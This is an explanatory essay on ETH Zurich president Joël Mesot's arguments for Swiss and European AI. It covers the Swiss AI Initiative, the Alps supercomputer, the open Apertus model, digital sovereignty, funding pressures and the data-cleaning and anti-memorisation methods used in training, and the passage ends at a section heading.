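# Joël Mesot's case for AI built in Switzerland and Europe

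## Who is Joël Mesot, and what has Switzerland built?

Joël Mesot is a Swiss physicist who has been president of ETH Zurich since January 2019. ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne are Switzerland's two federal universities of science and technology. During his presidency, the two universities started a joint research programme on large AI models and built a language model called Apertus, which anyone can download, study and change. Mesot has described it as the start of AI development based on Swiss and European values. His remark is part of a wider debate about whether small countries, or Europe as a whole, can avoid depending on a few foreign companies for AI.

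### Mesot and his office

Mesot grew up in Geneva and studied physics at ETH Zurich, where he completed a doctorate in 1992 on high-temperature superconductors, which need less extreme cold than ordinary superconductors to lose their electrical resistance. He then worked at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a federal research centre, and became its director in August 2008, his last post before the ETH presidency. The ETH Board, which supervises ETH Zurich and EPFL, announced in *President of ETH Zurich Joël Mesot to hand over the baton* (2025) that he would not stand for a third term. Günther Dissertori, a particle physicist and ETH's rector since 2022, will succeed him on 1 January 2027, according to the Federal Council's *Günther Dissertori to become the new president of ETH Zurich* (2026). The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, elects both universities' presidents for four-year terms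 on the ETH Board's recommendation.

An ETH president runs the institution but does not direct its research. Under the *Federal Act of 4 October 1991 on the Federal Institutes of Technology* (ETH Act), he has overall responsibility for management, answers to the ETH Board, and decides whatever the rules do not assign to another body. The ETH Board's 2003 ordinance lets the executive board, made up of the president and colleagues he has proposed, create and close research units. The executive board decides by simple majority, and the president breaks ties. The ETH Board appoints new professors on the application of the presidents of ETH Zurich and EPFL, as in its *10 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026). But the 2003 ordinance makes the research units responsible for their research, and the ETH Act guarantees both universities freedom in teaching, learning and research.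 The Federal Council sets strategic objectives and Parliament has ultimate oversight, according to *The ETH Domain*, a page by the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI).

So a president can help to found an AI institute, propose its professors and argue for its funding, but researchers choose a model's training data and design. The executive boards of ETH Zurich and EPFL approved their joint AI institute, and the ETH Board allocated money for its main programme. Mesot sits on that board by virtue of his office, as the Federal Council's *President, vice president and members of ETH Board reappointed* confirms. The technical report on Apertus, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), credits about a hundred team members, contributors, advisers and leads, but does not list Mesot among them.

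### The initiative, the computer and the institute

ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative on 4 December 2023. According to EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), its central aim was to train new large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and they drive chatbots such as ChatGPT. The founders also wanted specialised models for robotics, medicine and climate science. More than 75 professors had signed up by the launch, and the founders planned to pool the knowledge of around a dozen Swiss universities and research institutes.

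Computing time was the scarce resource. Researchers measure it in GPU hours, and one GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. These processors do many simple calculations side by side, and training a model consists mostly of such calculations. The initiative started with ten million GPU hours to use over twelve months, roughly a tenth of the yearly capacity of the computer that was to supply them. EPFL compares this to a single processor running at full load for over 1,100 years. All 10,752 of the computer's main processors, working on nothing else, would take about 39 days.

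That machine is Alps, which ETH Zurich operates through the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs* lists 2,688 nodes, each with four Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and a sustained peak of 434.9 petaflops, or about 435 million billion calculations a second. The launch announcement gave February 2024 as the date Alps would go live, but CSCS installed the Nvidia chips in stages from January to June of that year and officially inaugurated the machine on 14 September. ETH Zurich's *New research infrastructure* (2024) reports that Alps, with only its first stage in place, already ranked sixth in the June 2024 Top500, the list of the world's fastest supercomputers. AI researchers share Alps with other users, for whom CSCS divides it into virtual clusters, including one that serves the national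 weather service, MeteoSwiss.

On 3 October 2024, the two universities announced the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), which gave the initiative a permanent organisation (The Swiss Times, *ETH Zurich and EPFL establish new national AI institute*, 2024). SNAI runs the Swiss AI Initiative and adds education and innovation to its research. The two universities are equally represented on SNAI's supervisory, management and research bodies (ETH Board, *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*). Alexander Ilic and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche, the executive directors of the ETH and EPFL AI centres, manage the institute together.

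The budget is small. The ETH Board decided to give the initiative CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, an average of CHF 5 million a year. ETH Zurich, EPFL and outside partners also contribute, but the founding announcement gives no amounts. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* mentions 20 million twice, once as the investment behind the institute and once as backing from the ETH Domain (the two universities and four federal research institutes under the ETH Board), so a reader could arrive at a total of 40 million. The ETH Board's CHF 20 million is the safer figure because it is the only one given with a named decision and a period.

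It also doesn't cover the whole cost, since CSCS contributes the computing time separately, at a price not given in the announcements. The initiative has between 10 and 20 million GPU hours for research projects in 2026. Teams that want more than 500,000 hours compete in one of two calls a year, while teams that need less can apply at any time. Researchers from Europe and beyond may take part if at least one key member of the team belongs to the ETH Domain or, for the small grants, to a Swiss academic institution. EPFL says more than 800 researchers are behind the initiative, including 70 professors who specialise in AI.

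The most important industrial partner is Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company. It welcomed the initiative at its launch and later joined SNAI as a strategic partner. Swisscom says its role is to turn research into products for Swiss companies and authorities, and it offers Apertus to business customers on its own AI platform. It also supports the work on the models, though EPFL does not say how much Swisscom contributes. Other companies have joined since, including the watchmaker Audemars Piguet, which EPFL's *Advancing AI* lists as an industry member of SNAI.

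### Apertus

EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released Apertus, Latin for "open", on 2 September 2025. Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich lead the project. Most of their collaborators come from the same three institutions. Others come from the universities of Bern and Zurich, several Swiss universities of applied sciences, an Austrian research institute and the law firm Vischer.

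The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The model converts text into numbers and combines them with its parameters to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text. When it gives the actual next piece too low a probability, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. After enough repetitions, the parameters hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the finished parameters, called the model weights, can run the model on their own computer.

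Whether that computer can be an ordinary one depends on the model's size. In the common format of two bytes per parameter, the smaller Apertus takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good graphics card can hold. The larger one takes up about 140 gigabytes, more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory on a single Alps chip. This is why EPFL's *Apertus* recommends the smaller one for individuals. The larger one meets the goal SNAI set at its founding, to build models of over 50 billion parameters.

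A model reads and predicts text in pieces called tokens, which may be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. The team trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, nearly all from the web. That is equivalent to 150 million books of 100,000 tokens each. Training used up to 4,096 graphics processors at once, a little under two fifths of the main chips in Alps.

About 40 per cent of this text is in languages other than English, an unusually high share. EPFL says it covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh; Hernández-Cano and colleagues count 1,811. Apertus learned from this raw text in pretraining, the long first stage of training. In the much shorter second stage, post-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and answer questions, and the data for that stage cover 149 languages. In the remaining 1,600 or so, Apertus has seen some text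 but no examples of how to respond, so it may not be able to hold a conversation in all of them.

On 24 July 2026 the three institutions released version 1.5 of Apertus. In the CSCS announcement (2026), Jaggi describes it as an extension of the first model rather than a new one. The original could process only text, but version 1.5 can also process images and sound. It reasons better, follows instructions more reliably, and is better at using other software during a task. Shortly before, the team had released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for computers with little memory or processing power. The team plans regular updates over the coming years. The developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights for every version, which makes Apertus a fully open model. Most downloadable models are only open-weight, meaning the weights are public but the training data usually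 stay secret.

### Sovereignty and autonomy

A country or region has AI sovereignty if it can use, check and change the AI it relies on without needing permission from a foreign company or government. Autonomy would also require it to make everything itself, including chips.

Apertus shows that a country can be sovereign over the AI model it has and still depend on others for the next one. A Swiss hospital that has downloaded the weights can keep running and adapting the model on its own computers, whatever a supplier abroad decides. But Alps, the supercomputer that trained the model, is almost entirely American. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it, Nvidia and AMD supplied the processors, and even the training code extends Nvidia's Megatron-LM software. An export ban on chips would not affect the finished model, but it could well prevent the training of a successor once Alps needs replacing.

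The Swiss government has its own definition of the broader notion of digital sovereignty. On 26 November 2025 the Federal Council (2025) adopted a report on the subject at Parliament's request. According to its English press release, Switzerland is digitally sovereign if the state has "the capacity to act in the digital space" and can also monitor that space, so that it can carry out its tasks.

The German wording differs slightly from the press release. In *Digitale Souveränität der Schweiz*, a set of slides from the foreign ministry, Burrichter (2025) writes that the state must have the *erforderliche Kontroll- und Handlungsfähigkeit*. In *Swiss Government adopts report on Switzerland's digital sovereignty* (2026), von Meiss and Burrichter translate this as "the necessary control and capacity to act". Control is a stronger word than monitoring, and the press release has no equivalent of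 "necessary". That word matters because the control the state needs, which Burrichter places on a scale from dependence to self-sufficiency, varies with the task. A system that holds secret files calls for more control than one that publishes opening hours.

This definition is deliberately narrow. Von Meiss and Burrichter point out that other definitions place far-reaching demands on the state in economic and social matters, and that the government kept to the state's own functions because of constitutional principles such as subsidiarity and proportionality. Under the Federal Council's definition, a private company's dependence on an American chatbot is therefore a failure of digital sovereignty only if a task of the state depends on that company. It would still count as a gap in AI sovereignty, which concerns the country as a whole.

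*Digitale Souveränität der Bundesverwaltung*, a Federal Chancellery directive in force since 1 January 2026, tells federal offices that complete digital independence is unrealistic in most cases, but that they should at least preserve the ability to check how their digital resources work. The directive sorts technology into nine layers, from raw materials at the bottom to law and values at the top. Its rules do not cover the lowest three, which include microchips, because the administration has no direct influence there. The directive's worked example is an AI application that extracts information from official files. The office planning to introduce it has to ask whether it could run the software itself if necessary, or change supplier within a reasonable time.

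Burrichter's slides describe the worry among officials that great powers are willing to use the technologies they dominate as leverage, and cite the American Cloud Act and the technology sanctions against the International Criminal Court as examples of the risks. The Federal Council responded by setting up a working group across departments, and in December 2025 it made digital sovereignty one of three focus themes of its digital strategy for 2026. The November press release lists open-source software, a cloud strategy with several providers, the electronic identity and shared data spaces as existing measures that strengthen sovereignty, but does not include Apertus or Alps among them. A parliamentary motion from spring 2026 would have the government fund or organise pilot projects in AI, cybersecurity and open-source technology.

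## What has Mesot argued, and what have others at ETH said?

Mesot has made his case for Swiss and European AI in two short articles and a handful of interviews, mostly for business readers and donors. He talks about trust, cooperation and values. A colleague has made the sharper claim that Switzerland must not leave AI to a few multinational companies.

### Mesot's statements, 2024 to 2026

In the earliest interview, Mesot mentions AI only as a way to save money. Beauté's *I'm trying to protect the Swiss system* (2024) appeared in the magazine of the online bank Swissquote on 1 March 2024, three months after the launch of the Swiss AI Initiative. When Beauté asked whether ETH might limit student numbers, Mesot replied that it was looking for alternatives, including AI in teaching, to help reduce costs. He did not mention the initiative, but he explained why the state should fund research.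 Companies concentrate on applied research that pays off in the short or medium term, he said, while basic research takes too long and is too risky for them. His example was magnetic resonance imaging, which grew out of basic research on atomic nuclei in the 1940s.

That November, at the university's anniversary ceremony, he called ETH a bridge-builder and asked for more forces that "unite and do not divide". The account of his speech in the ETH Board's *We need more time to reflect* includes no remarks on AI.

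Mesot's first article on the subject, the World Economic Forum's *These 3 GenAI examples show the power of science diplomacy* (2025), is also about bridge-building. It appeared in January, for the Forum's annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Science diplomacy means using scientific cooperation to keep countries in contact when their politicians are at odds. Mesot's model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which served as neutral ground during the Cold War. He calls Switzerland a "neutral broker" and gives examples of what such a country can do with AI. Researchers from ETH, EPFL, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the ETH spin-off LatticeFlow AI had translated the EU's AI Act into measurable technical requirements and tested how well existing models met them. Others at ETH had built a planning tool for medical supplies that saved the Red Cross an estimated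 CHF 3.6 million in 2023, and were working with the UN on forecasts of armed conflict. He does not mention the plan to build a Swiss language model, although ETH and EPFL had announced it three months earlier.

In *Looking ahead*, an interview about his plans for 2025, Mesot called the new institute, SNAI, "ground-breaking" and said it should both develop AI and make sure that people use it responsibly. The ETH Zurich Foundation, which raises donations for the university, published the interview for its supporters.

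His fullest statement is *Scaling trustworthy AI*, a second article for the World Economic Forum, from January 2026, four months after the release of Apertus. In it he calls AI a "strategic priority", now more than ever. He argues that the world has agreed on principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and that putting them into practice is harder. He thinks universities are well placed to help because they can act as "honest brokers", free of commercial and political pressure. He presents Apertus as an example of matching words with deeds (*joindre le geste à la parole*), because its makers published the design, weights, training data and methods.

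The remark about values followed on 2 April 2026, in the ETH Zurich Foundation's annual report for donors. In *Science in an ever-changing world* (2026), the editors asked Mesot which topics ETH was focusing on. He named Apertus, which he described as open, transparent and comprehensible and saw as the start of AI development "based on Swiss and European values". He then went straight on to a second example of research that ETH had turned into something useful, a computer model that predicts landslides and avalanches. He did not say which values he meant, or how Swiss values differ from European ones.

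On 6 December 2026 the news site watson published a farewell interview with Mesot, Walker's *Welche Berufe wird es bald nicht mehr geben?* (2026) ("Which jobs will soon no longer exist?"). According to its introduction, the interview covers his greatest mistake, a lunch with the federal councillor Guy Parmelin and why the skier Marco Odermatt gives him hope. The introduction does not include his answer on jobs or any views on foreign AI companies. He is due to discuss science and democracy with Alain Berset, the secretary general of the Council of Europe, on 14 December, in ETH Zurich's *Global Lecture Series* (2026).

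Mesot does not name dependence on American or Chinese companies as a problem in any of the articles and interviews from March 2024 to April 2026. He comes closest in the Swissquote interview, where he discusses research partners. He told Beauté that joint projects with the United States were expensive to set up, because ETH had to negotiate intellectual property rights from scratch each time, and that Switzerland would have to stabilise its electricity grid with Europe rather than with China.

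### What his colleagues said about sovereignty

Christian Wolfrum, then ETH's vice president for research, first made the argument from dependence when the Swiss AI Initiative was launched in December 2023. According to the launch text on the EPFL site, computing power for AI is scarce and mostly belongs to a handful of large multinationals. Wolfrum concluded that science must take the lead in AI "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations". He said this was the only way the universities could guarantee independent research and Switzerland's digital sovereignty.

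The text does not quote Mesot. Wolfrum also spoke for ETH when it founded SNAI in October 2024, and a photograph published by ETH Zurich shows that he represented its management at the inauguration of Alps. As vice president for research, he is the natural spokesman for a research programme, so Mesot's absence is no sign that he disagreed, but it does mean that nobody can quote the sovereignty argument as his.

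Some of Mesot's phrases first appeared in the institution's announcements. In the SNAI announcement, which the ETH Board published, Wolfrum said ETH and EPFL wanted a research environment that could establish Switzerland as a location for "inclusive, reliable, transparent, and trustworthy AI". A few months later Mesot told the ETH Zurich Foundation that the new research environment should make Switzerland a location for "trustworthy, reliable and transparent AI". The SNAI announcement also promised a model aligned with "Swiss values, such as trustworthiness, open source and transparency". That phrase is probably the best guide to what Mesot meant in April 2026, since he described Apertus with such similar adjectives, though he added the word "European".

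The people who build Apertus give more practical reasons. In slides published by CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, lists the freedom to work on what matters to the Swiss team, such as many languages, legal compliance and local values. Another reason is control over use, because an organisation can run the model on its own premises, keep its data there and avoid being tied to one supplier. The developers regard Apertus as Europe's answer to the American AI giants, according to a film by Sabine Olff for the broadcaster DW (2025). In July 2026 the three institutions described their long-term goal in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* as a "sovereign AI infrastructure". So sovereignty is an official aim of the project, though Mesot has preferred to talk about trust and values.

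Judging AI by its trustworthiness can lead to different choices from judging it by its independence from foreign firms. If an American company published a fair and accountable model with all its data and methods, the model would meet every standard that Mesot sets for trustworthy AI, but Wolfrum could still object that the next version would depend on a multinational. A secretive Swiss company with its own data centre would reduce the country's reliance on foreign firms, but its model would fail Mesot's test of transparency.

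### The argument step by step

Mesot has never set out his reasoning as a chain of steps. Put together from his statements, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI is a strategic priority. (He states this.)
2. AI carries the values of the people who build it. (Inferred. He states only that developers can build values in.)
3. Universities can act as honest brokers, free of commercial pressure. (He states this.)
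4. So public institutions should build AI as well as comment on it. (Inferred from his praise of Apertus.)

The claim about values rests on what he calls "ethics-by-design", the practice of building fairness, privacy and accountability into algorithms and datasets from the start. This is plausible for language models, because their developers choose the training text and the sample answers used in post-training. But it gives Switzerland a reason to build its own models only if foreign developers hold different values or neglect the ones they share.

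The first possibility is hard to reconcile with Mesot's own examples. Fairness, transparency and accountability are not specific to Switzerland, and his *Scaling trustworthy AI* cites a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The second fits his words better. If everyone professes the same principles but few developers act on them, a country that does has something to offer. Mesot makes this point with his phrase about matching words with deeds.

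The argument that an honest broker should also build AI is weaker. A broker's independence is a reason to trust its judgement of other people's AI, but not obviously a reason for it to make its own. It may even be a reason against doing so, because a university that publishes a model has a stake in how that model is judged. ETH researchers helped to design the tests for compliance with the AI Act, and ETH has since released a model that can be evaluated with such tests.

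Schlag, rather than Mesot, offers a good reply to this. His slides include a line from Richard Feynman's blackboard, "What I cannot create, I do not understand". Researchers who have trained a large model know where the problems arise, and they can teach students who will have to check or build such systems. ETH can reduce the conflict of interest by publishing enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

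Mesot's general case for public research does not fill the gap either. He told Beauté that the state must fund basic research because industry finds it too slow and too risky. But companies spend enormous sums on large language models and bring them to market quickly. They rarely supply a model whose data and methods anyone can study, so a public institution can justify its spending by providing one. That justification rests on the model's openness and has little to do with the slowness of basic research.

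Mesot comes closest to stating the conclusion when discussing another project. In December 2023, when ETH announced plans for a centre in Germany, he said that digital transformation was one of the keys to solving problems such as climate change and cyberattacks, and that universities had a "special responsibility" to contribute. The remark appears in the ETH Zurich Foundation's *Long-term partnership with the Dieter Schwarz Foundation*. That responsibility could mean training a language model, but it could equally mean advising governments or educating engineers.

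### Working with Meta and IBM

Both of Mesot's articles for the World Economic Forum praise the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. In the 2026 article he writes that Meta, IBM and more than 50 other organisations, including ETH and CERN, founded it, and that it grew to over 140 members in 23 countries within a year. ETH's vice president warned against leaving AI to a few multinationals, but the university co-founded the alliance with two of them, Meta and IBM. ETH's AI Ethics and Policy Network has worked with the alliance on a roadmap for open-source AI in Europe.

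This need not conflict with sovereignty, because joining an association does not give the other members a veto over the AI that Switzerland uses. Cooperation would be a problem only if ETH came to rely on something a partner could withdraw, such as a licence or privileged access to a model. Apertus does not depend on a partner's model, because the Swiss team trained it from scratch. CSCS published slides that present Meta's Llama 3 as a competitor and Apertus as comparable to it.

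Mesot's case for autonomy leaves room for cooperation, since he has never asked Switzerland to make everything at home. He writes that AI requires "international cooperation, institutional capacity and culturally adaptable approaches". On this view, a country needs enough skill of its own to adapt AI to its needs, and it gains much of that skill by working with others.

The alliance is harder to reconcile with the idea of an honest broker. Meta released its Llama models with open weights, so it had a commercial interest in how European governments define and regulate open AI. A university that helps write a roadmap on this subject in an association founded by Meta may still give sound advice, but readers have reason to ask who else influenced the roadmap. In his 2025 article, Mesot called the group "IBM's AI Alliance".

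His use of the word "broker" creates a similar tension. In 2025 he used it for Switzerland, as a neutral country that brings opponents together. By April 2026 he was speaking of AI with Swiss and European values, which sounds more like taking a side. The two positions are compatible if Swiss developers show others how to build AI that respects local values and let each country decide what its values are.

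### The Heilbronn campus and its funder

The hardest case for Mesot's claim that universities work without commercial pressure is the campus ETH is setting up in Heilbronn, in southern Germany, because the Dieter Schwarz Foundation is funding it. Swissinfo reported that the foundation belongs to the founder of the discount supermarket chain Lidl. The campus is for teaching and research on responsible digital transformation, and Mesot initiated it, according to his biography on the World Economic Forum's site.

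In *ETH Zurich Campus Heilbronn*, the campus's managing director, De Lorenzi (2026), describes a 30-year agreement that pays for 15 new professorships in Heilbronn and five in Zurich. He expects about 300 employees and 750 students, and calls the gift the largest in ETH's history. It grew out of a smaller gift in 2022, when the same foundation paid for two professorships and for fellowships at the ETH AI Center, according to the ETH Zurich Foundation's *Dieter Schwarz Foundation funds professorships and talented researchers at ETH Zurich* (2022).

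Mesot said in Times Higher Education's *ETH Zurich plans German campus with donations from foundation* that the partnership lets ETH develop its research and teaching, particularly in AI, to an extent that "would not be possible with regular ETH funding and structures". A private donor therefore decides how far ETH can expand part of its AI work.

That gives the foundation influence, though it does not necessarily put pressure on researchers. The foundation is a non-profit organisation and sells nothing itself. Swiss law protects ETH's freedom of research, and there is no evidence that the foundation has told a professor what to find. But a donor can shape a university without interfering in any study. Twenty professorships steer much talent towards the donor's chosen fields for a generation, and a university that hopes for another gift has a reason not to offend the donor. Mesot described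 the benefit for the university in April 2026, when he told the donors' foundation that philanthropy makes "bold decisions possible – and speed".

Companies have closer ties to Apertus itself. Swisscom is a strategic partner of SNAI and sells access to the model, and the SNAI announcement mentions further third-party funds without naming their sources. ETH also has commercial interests. Its researchers founded 43 companies in 2023, a record that Mesot was proud of. *Scaling trustworthy AI* recommends the product of one ETH spin-off, LatticeFlow, as a way to bring AI models into use in hospitals and banks.

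So Mesot's claim that universities are free of commercial pressure is true only in comparison with commercial developers. A university does not need a language model to earn back billions, and it can publish what a company would keep secret. His case would be stronger if he based it on disclosure of who pays for what.

ETH's expansion in Heilbronn, Germany, with German money also shows that Mesot's idea of home-grown AI is European and not a pursuit of national self-sufficiency. De Lorenzi's presentation includes a slide with Mesot's name and the heading "We want to play to Europe's strengths", among them talent and visionary ideas.

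### Budget cuts and the Horizon programme

Private money matters more when public money shrinks, and Mesot has warned about cuts in public funding more often than about AI suppliers. In March 2024 he told Beauté that the federal contribution to ETH would fall by 4 per cent in 2025. With inflation and rising student numbers, he put the effective loss since 2022 at nearly 10 per cent. There were already 37 students for every professor, up from 29 ten years earlier. The published interview gives the cut as CHF 50 million a month, but this must be a slip for 50 million a year, because if 50 million a month were 4 per cent, the annual budget would be 15 billion. Swissinfo's *ETH Zurich president refutes Federal Council's claim on financial reserves* also gives the total as 50 million. The government thought ETH could cover the cut from reserves of CHF 1.4 billion, but Mesot said this was impossible.

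CHF 50 million is ten times what the ETH Board gives the Swiss AI Initiative in an average year. The pressure continued after 2025. In March 2025, the ETH Board discussed the budgets for 2026 and beyond in light of Relief Package 27, a federal savings programme. In April 2026, Mesot still described funding as "an ongoing topic".

Mesot also warned about Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Switzerland lost full membership in 2021, after the Federal Council broke off talks with the EU on a wider agreement. ETH had received about CHF 100 million a year in grants from the European Research Council, and the Swiss National Science Foundation replaced most of it, leaving a gap of some CHF 12 million in overheads. Mesot worried more about people than about money. Swiss researchers could no longer lead large European projects, every candidate for a post asked about Europe, and some scientists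 had left for places such as Germany's Max Planck institutes. Quantum researchers no longer received invitations to conferences.

He has largely got what he wanted on this point. In November 2025, Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement that restored Swiss membership of Horizon Europe, backdated to the start of that year. He had also asked for stability, and said the worst outcome would be a short agreement followed by another exclusion. The current programme ends in 2027, so stability will depend on the terms for its successor.

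The outside powers Mesot has publicly worried about are therefore the Swiss government and the EU. Whatever Silicon Valley does, either can weaken Swiss AI research by cutting the budget that pays for professors or by making it harder to recruit them.

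## How is openness meant to serve sovereignty and the public interest?

Mesot praises Apertus for what its makers published. The developers link publication to sovereignty more directly. In the technical report on version 1.5, EPFL and its partners present AI that public institutions build in the open as the alternative to depending on a few providers. The idea is that people who have their own copy of a model, and the records of how it was made, need nobody's permission to keep using it. How far that is true depends on which parts they have and what they can afford to do with them.

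### What the release contains

The weights matter most, because no supplier can switch off a user's own copy, raise its price or change its behaviour. The team distributes them through Hugging Face, an American platform for AI models, and users must first agree to an acceptable-use policy. The irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence lets users change the model, build it into products and pass on copies. If Hugging Face removed the files, users could still run and share the copies they already had.

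The team also publishes intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights from earlier points in training. Researchers can use them to find out when a model developed an unwanted behavior, and developers can continue training from one instead of starting over. The team made version 1.5 by training the first version further. EPFL and its partners estimate that the main runs used 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, against roughly 5 for the original. Most of the smaller model's part of those runs took 225,000 GPU hours, or about nine days on 1,024 processors. A company or university with a large cluster could do a run of that size without the Swiss team's help.

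Rebuilding Apertus from scratch is much harder. The training code is online, with a list of every dataset, its exact version and its licence. But other providers host most of the data, so anyone repeating the training depends on them to keep the right versions available. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the larger model would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors. According to *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), the electricity alone cost more than a million francs, and Switzerland was fortunate to have bought its chips before the United States restricted their export.

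The last item is the Swiss AI Charter, a statement of values with eleven articles on how the model should behave, including preventing harm, respecting privacy and keeping humans in control. The Charter draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, federalism and multilingualism, so it is the closest thing to a written account of the Swiss values that Mesot left undefined. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, on average 97 per cent of those who took a side agreed with each article. This is weak evidence that the values are specificallySwiss, since few people anywhere would object to "clear, accurate, and useful responses".

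To apply the charter to controversial topics, the team used Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score possible answers against it from 1 to 9. They then trained Apertus to prefer the higher-scoring answers, many of which were generated by Qwen and Meta's Llama models. Relying on a Chinese model to train Apertus in Swiss values is far from autonomy, but it is compatible with sovereignty because Alibaba had already released the weights and could not have prevented this use.

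| What a user can do | Closed commercial service | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on their own computers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep it if the supplier withdraws | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adapt it | Only as the supplier allows | Yes, within the licence | Yes, and from earlier checkpoints too |
| Check the training data | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Repeat the training | No | No | Yes, with a supercomputer |

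The weights provide most of the freedom to leave a supplier. The rest of the release mainly helps people check the model, and even complete records do not explain everything it does. For example, answers from version 1.5 sometimes name another company as its creator, particularly in less common languages. The team checked the post-training data and found nothing that gave the model another company's identity. It suspects the cause is text generated by other AI models, which may pass on their traits even when it does not name their maker.

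### Cleaning the data

Developers who publish their training data invite objections from anyone whose work is in it. The Apertus team tried to respect the wishes of website owners, who can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors what not to copy. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version in force when they collected a page, so a newspaper that blocked AI companies in 2024 may still have its 2015 articles in their training data.

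Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied websites' later opt-outs to text that had already been collected. They checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language and million non-English web domains that supplied the most text. If a file barred AI crawlers, they deleted all of that site's text from 2013 to 2024. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the non-English tokens.

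Excluding pages whose owners opt out appears to do little harm. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), members of the project compared models trained with and without those pages and found no significant gap in performance. However, they could test only fairly small models and warn that the gap may grow as more owners opt out.

The method treats a website's silence as consent. For one large collection of web pages with images, EPFL and its partners calculated that keeping only domains with a robots.txt file on record would have discarded 96 per cent of the material. They instead removed only the domains known to object, which discarded 2 per cent. Most of the collection therefore comes from sites whose wishes nobody checked. An owner who objects now can keep their text out of future training data, but cannot remove it from weights that people have already downloaded.

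The filters for personal and toxic content also remove less than their names suggest. The first replaces email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with neutral markers, but not names or home addresses. The second uses classifiers, small programs that give each document a toxicity score, to remove the most toxic 5 per cent in each language it covers. It covers nine of the more than 1,800 languages.

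Respecting licences reduced performance more than respecting robots.txt did. For post-training, the team rejected datasets that barred commercial use or had unclear terms. In a trial with one common set of examples, the average score on 13 tests fell by about 7 per cent, based on the individual results that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list. (Their text gives 5.8 per cent, but the scores behind that figure match a single test of social bias.) On a strictly marked version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the score fell from 51 to 25 per cent. The team accepted the loss for the sake of responsible development.

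One more measure changes the training itself. A model that sees a passage often enough may learn to recite it, which can breach copyright or expose private information. The team used a variant of the goldfish loss, a training method that leaves small gaps in what the model learns. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gives the actual next token, xᵢ, based on the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if training counts the token and 0 if it skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens counted. Apertus's training skipped about one token in 50. A fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones, so training skips the same tokens each time a passage appears. When the model starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

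To test this, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, repeating each between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the model the opening of a passage and scored its next 500 tokens from 0 to 1 by how much of the original text reappeared in the right order. The larger model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times, so repetition made almost no difference.

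However, 22 of the 10,672 passages scored 0.7 or more, all from famous texts such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web holds many slightly different copies of these texts, and a single changed line break can move the gaps, so words hidden in one copy may be visible in another. The method therefore protects widely circulated texts least. This is harmless for Shakespeare's plays, but it could matter for popular song lyrics still in copyright.

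SATW calls Apertus the only large language model fully compatible with the EU's AI Act, but the developers, EPFL and its partners, only describe the steps they took and "make no claim about their legal sufficiency".

### Why the public should pay

The developers also make a case for openness that doesn't rest on concerns about foreign suppliers. In EPFL's announcement of the first release, Schlag said that Apertus was "built for the public good". Joshua Tan, who leads a project that gives the public access to such models, told EPFL that AI could be "a form of public infrastructure like highways, water, or electricity".

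The weights behave like a public good in the economist's sense. One more download takes nothing away from existing users, so charging for it would only shut people out. Running the model is different, because every answer uses processors and electricity that somebody has to pay for. A government that funds only the training leaves those running costs uncovered. CSCS has gone further by launching a service that runs version 1.5 for Swiss academics.

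Public funding makes most sense where a market is too small to attract companies, as with Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. For the first version, the team assembled some 46,000 training examples, including dictionary entries, translated sentences and exercises in telling the varieties apart. After further work for version 1.5, bilingual raters scored translations from German into Sursilvan, one of the varieties, without knowing which model had produced them. They gave the smaller Apertus model 77 out of 100, and two other European models 3.5 and 0. The raters came from the team and its professional contacts, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to bias. Swiss German has gained less, with translations from English into the Bern and St. Gallen dialects scoring only 34 and 28.

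Another benefit is training people. SATW concedes that Apertus is far behind its better-funded competitors, but argues that comparing it with ChatGPT is the wrong way to judge it, because few students elsewhere get to work on a modern language model during their degree. Bosselut and Jaggi make a similar case in EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. They want other organisations to build on the model, and Jaggi regards openness as a way to attract talent. Switzerland would still get these benefits if most Swiss people kept using American chatbots.

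### A canton with confidential files

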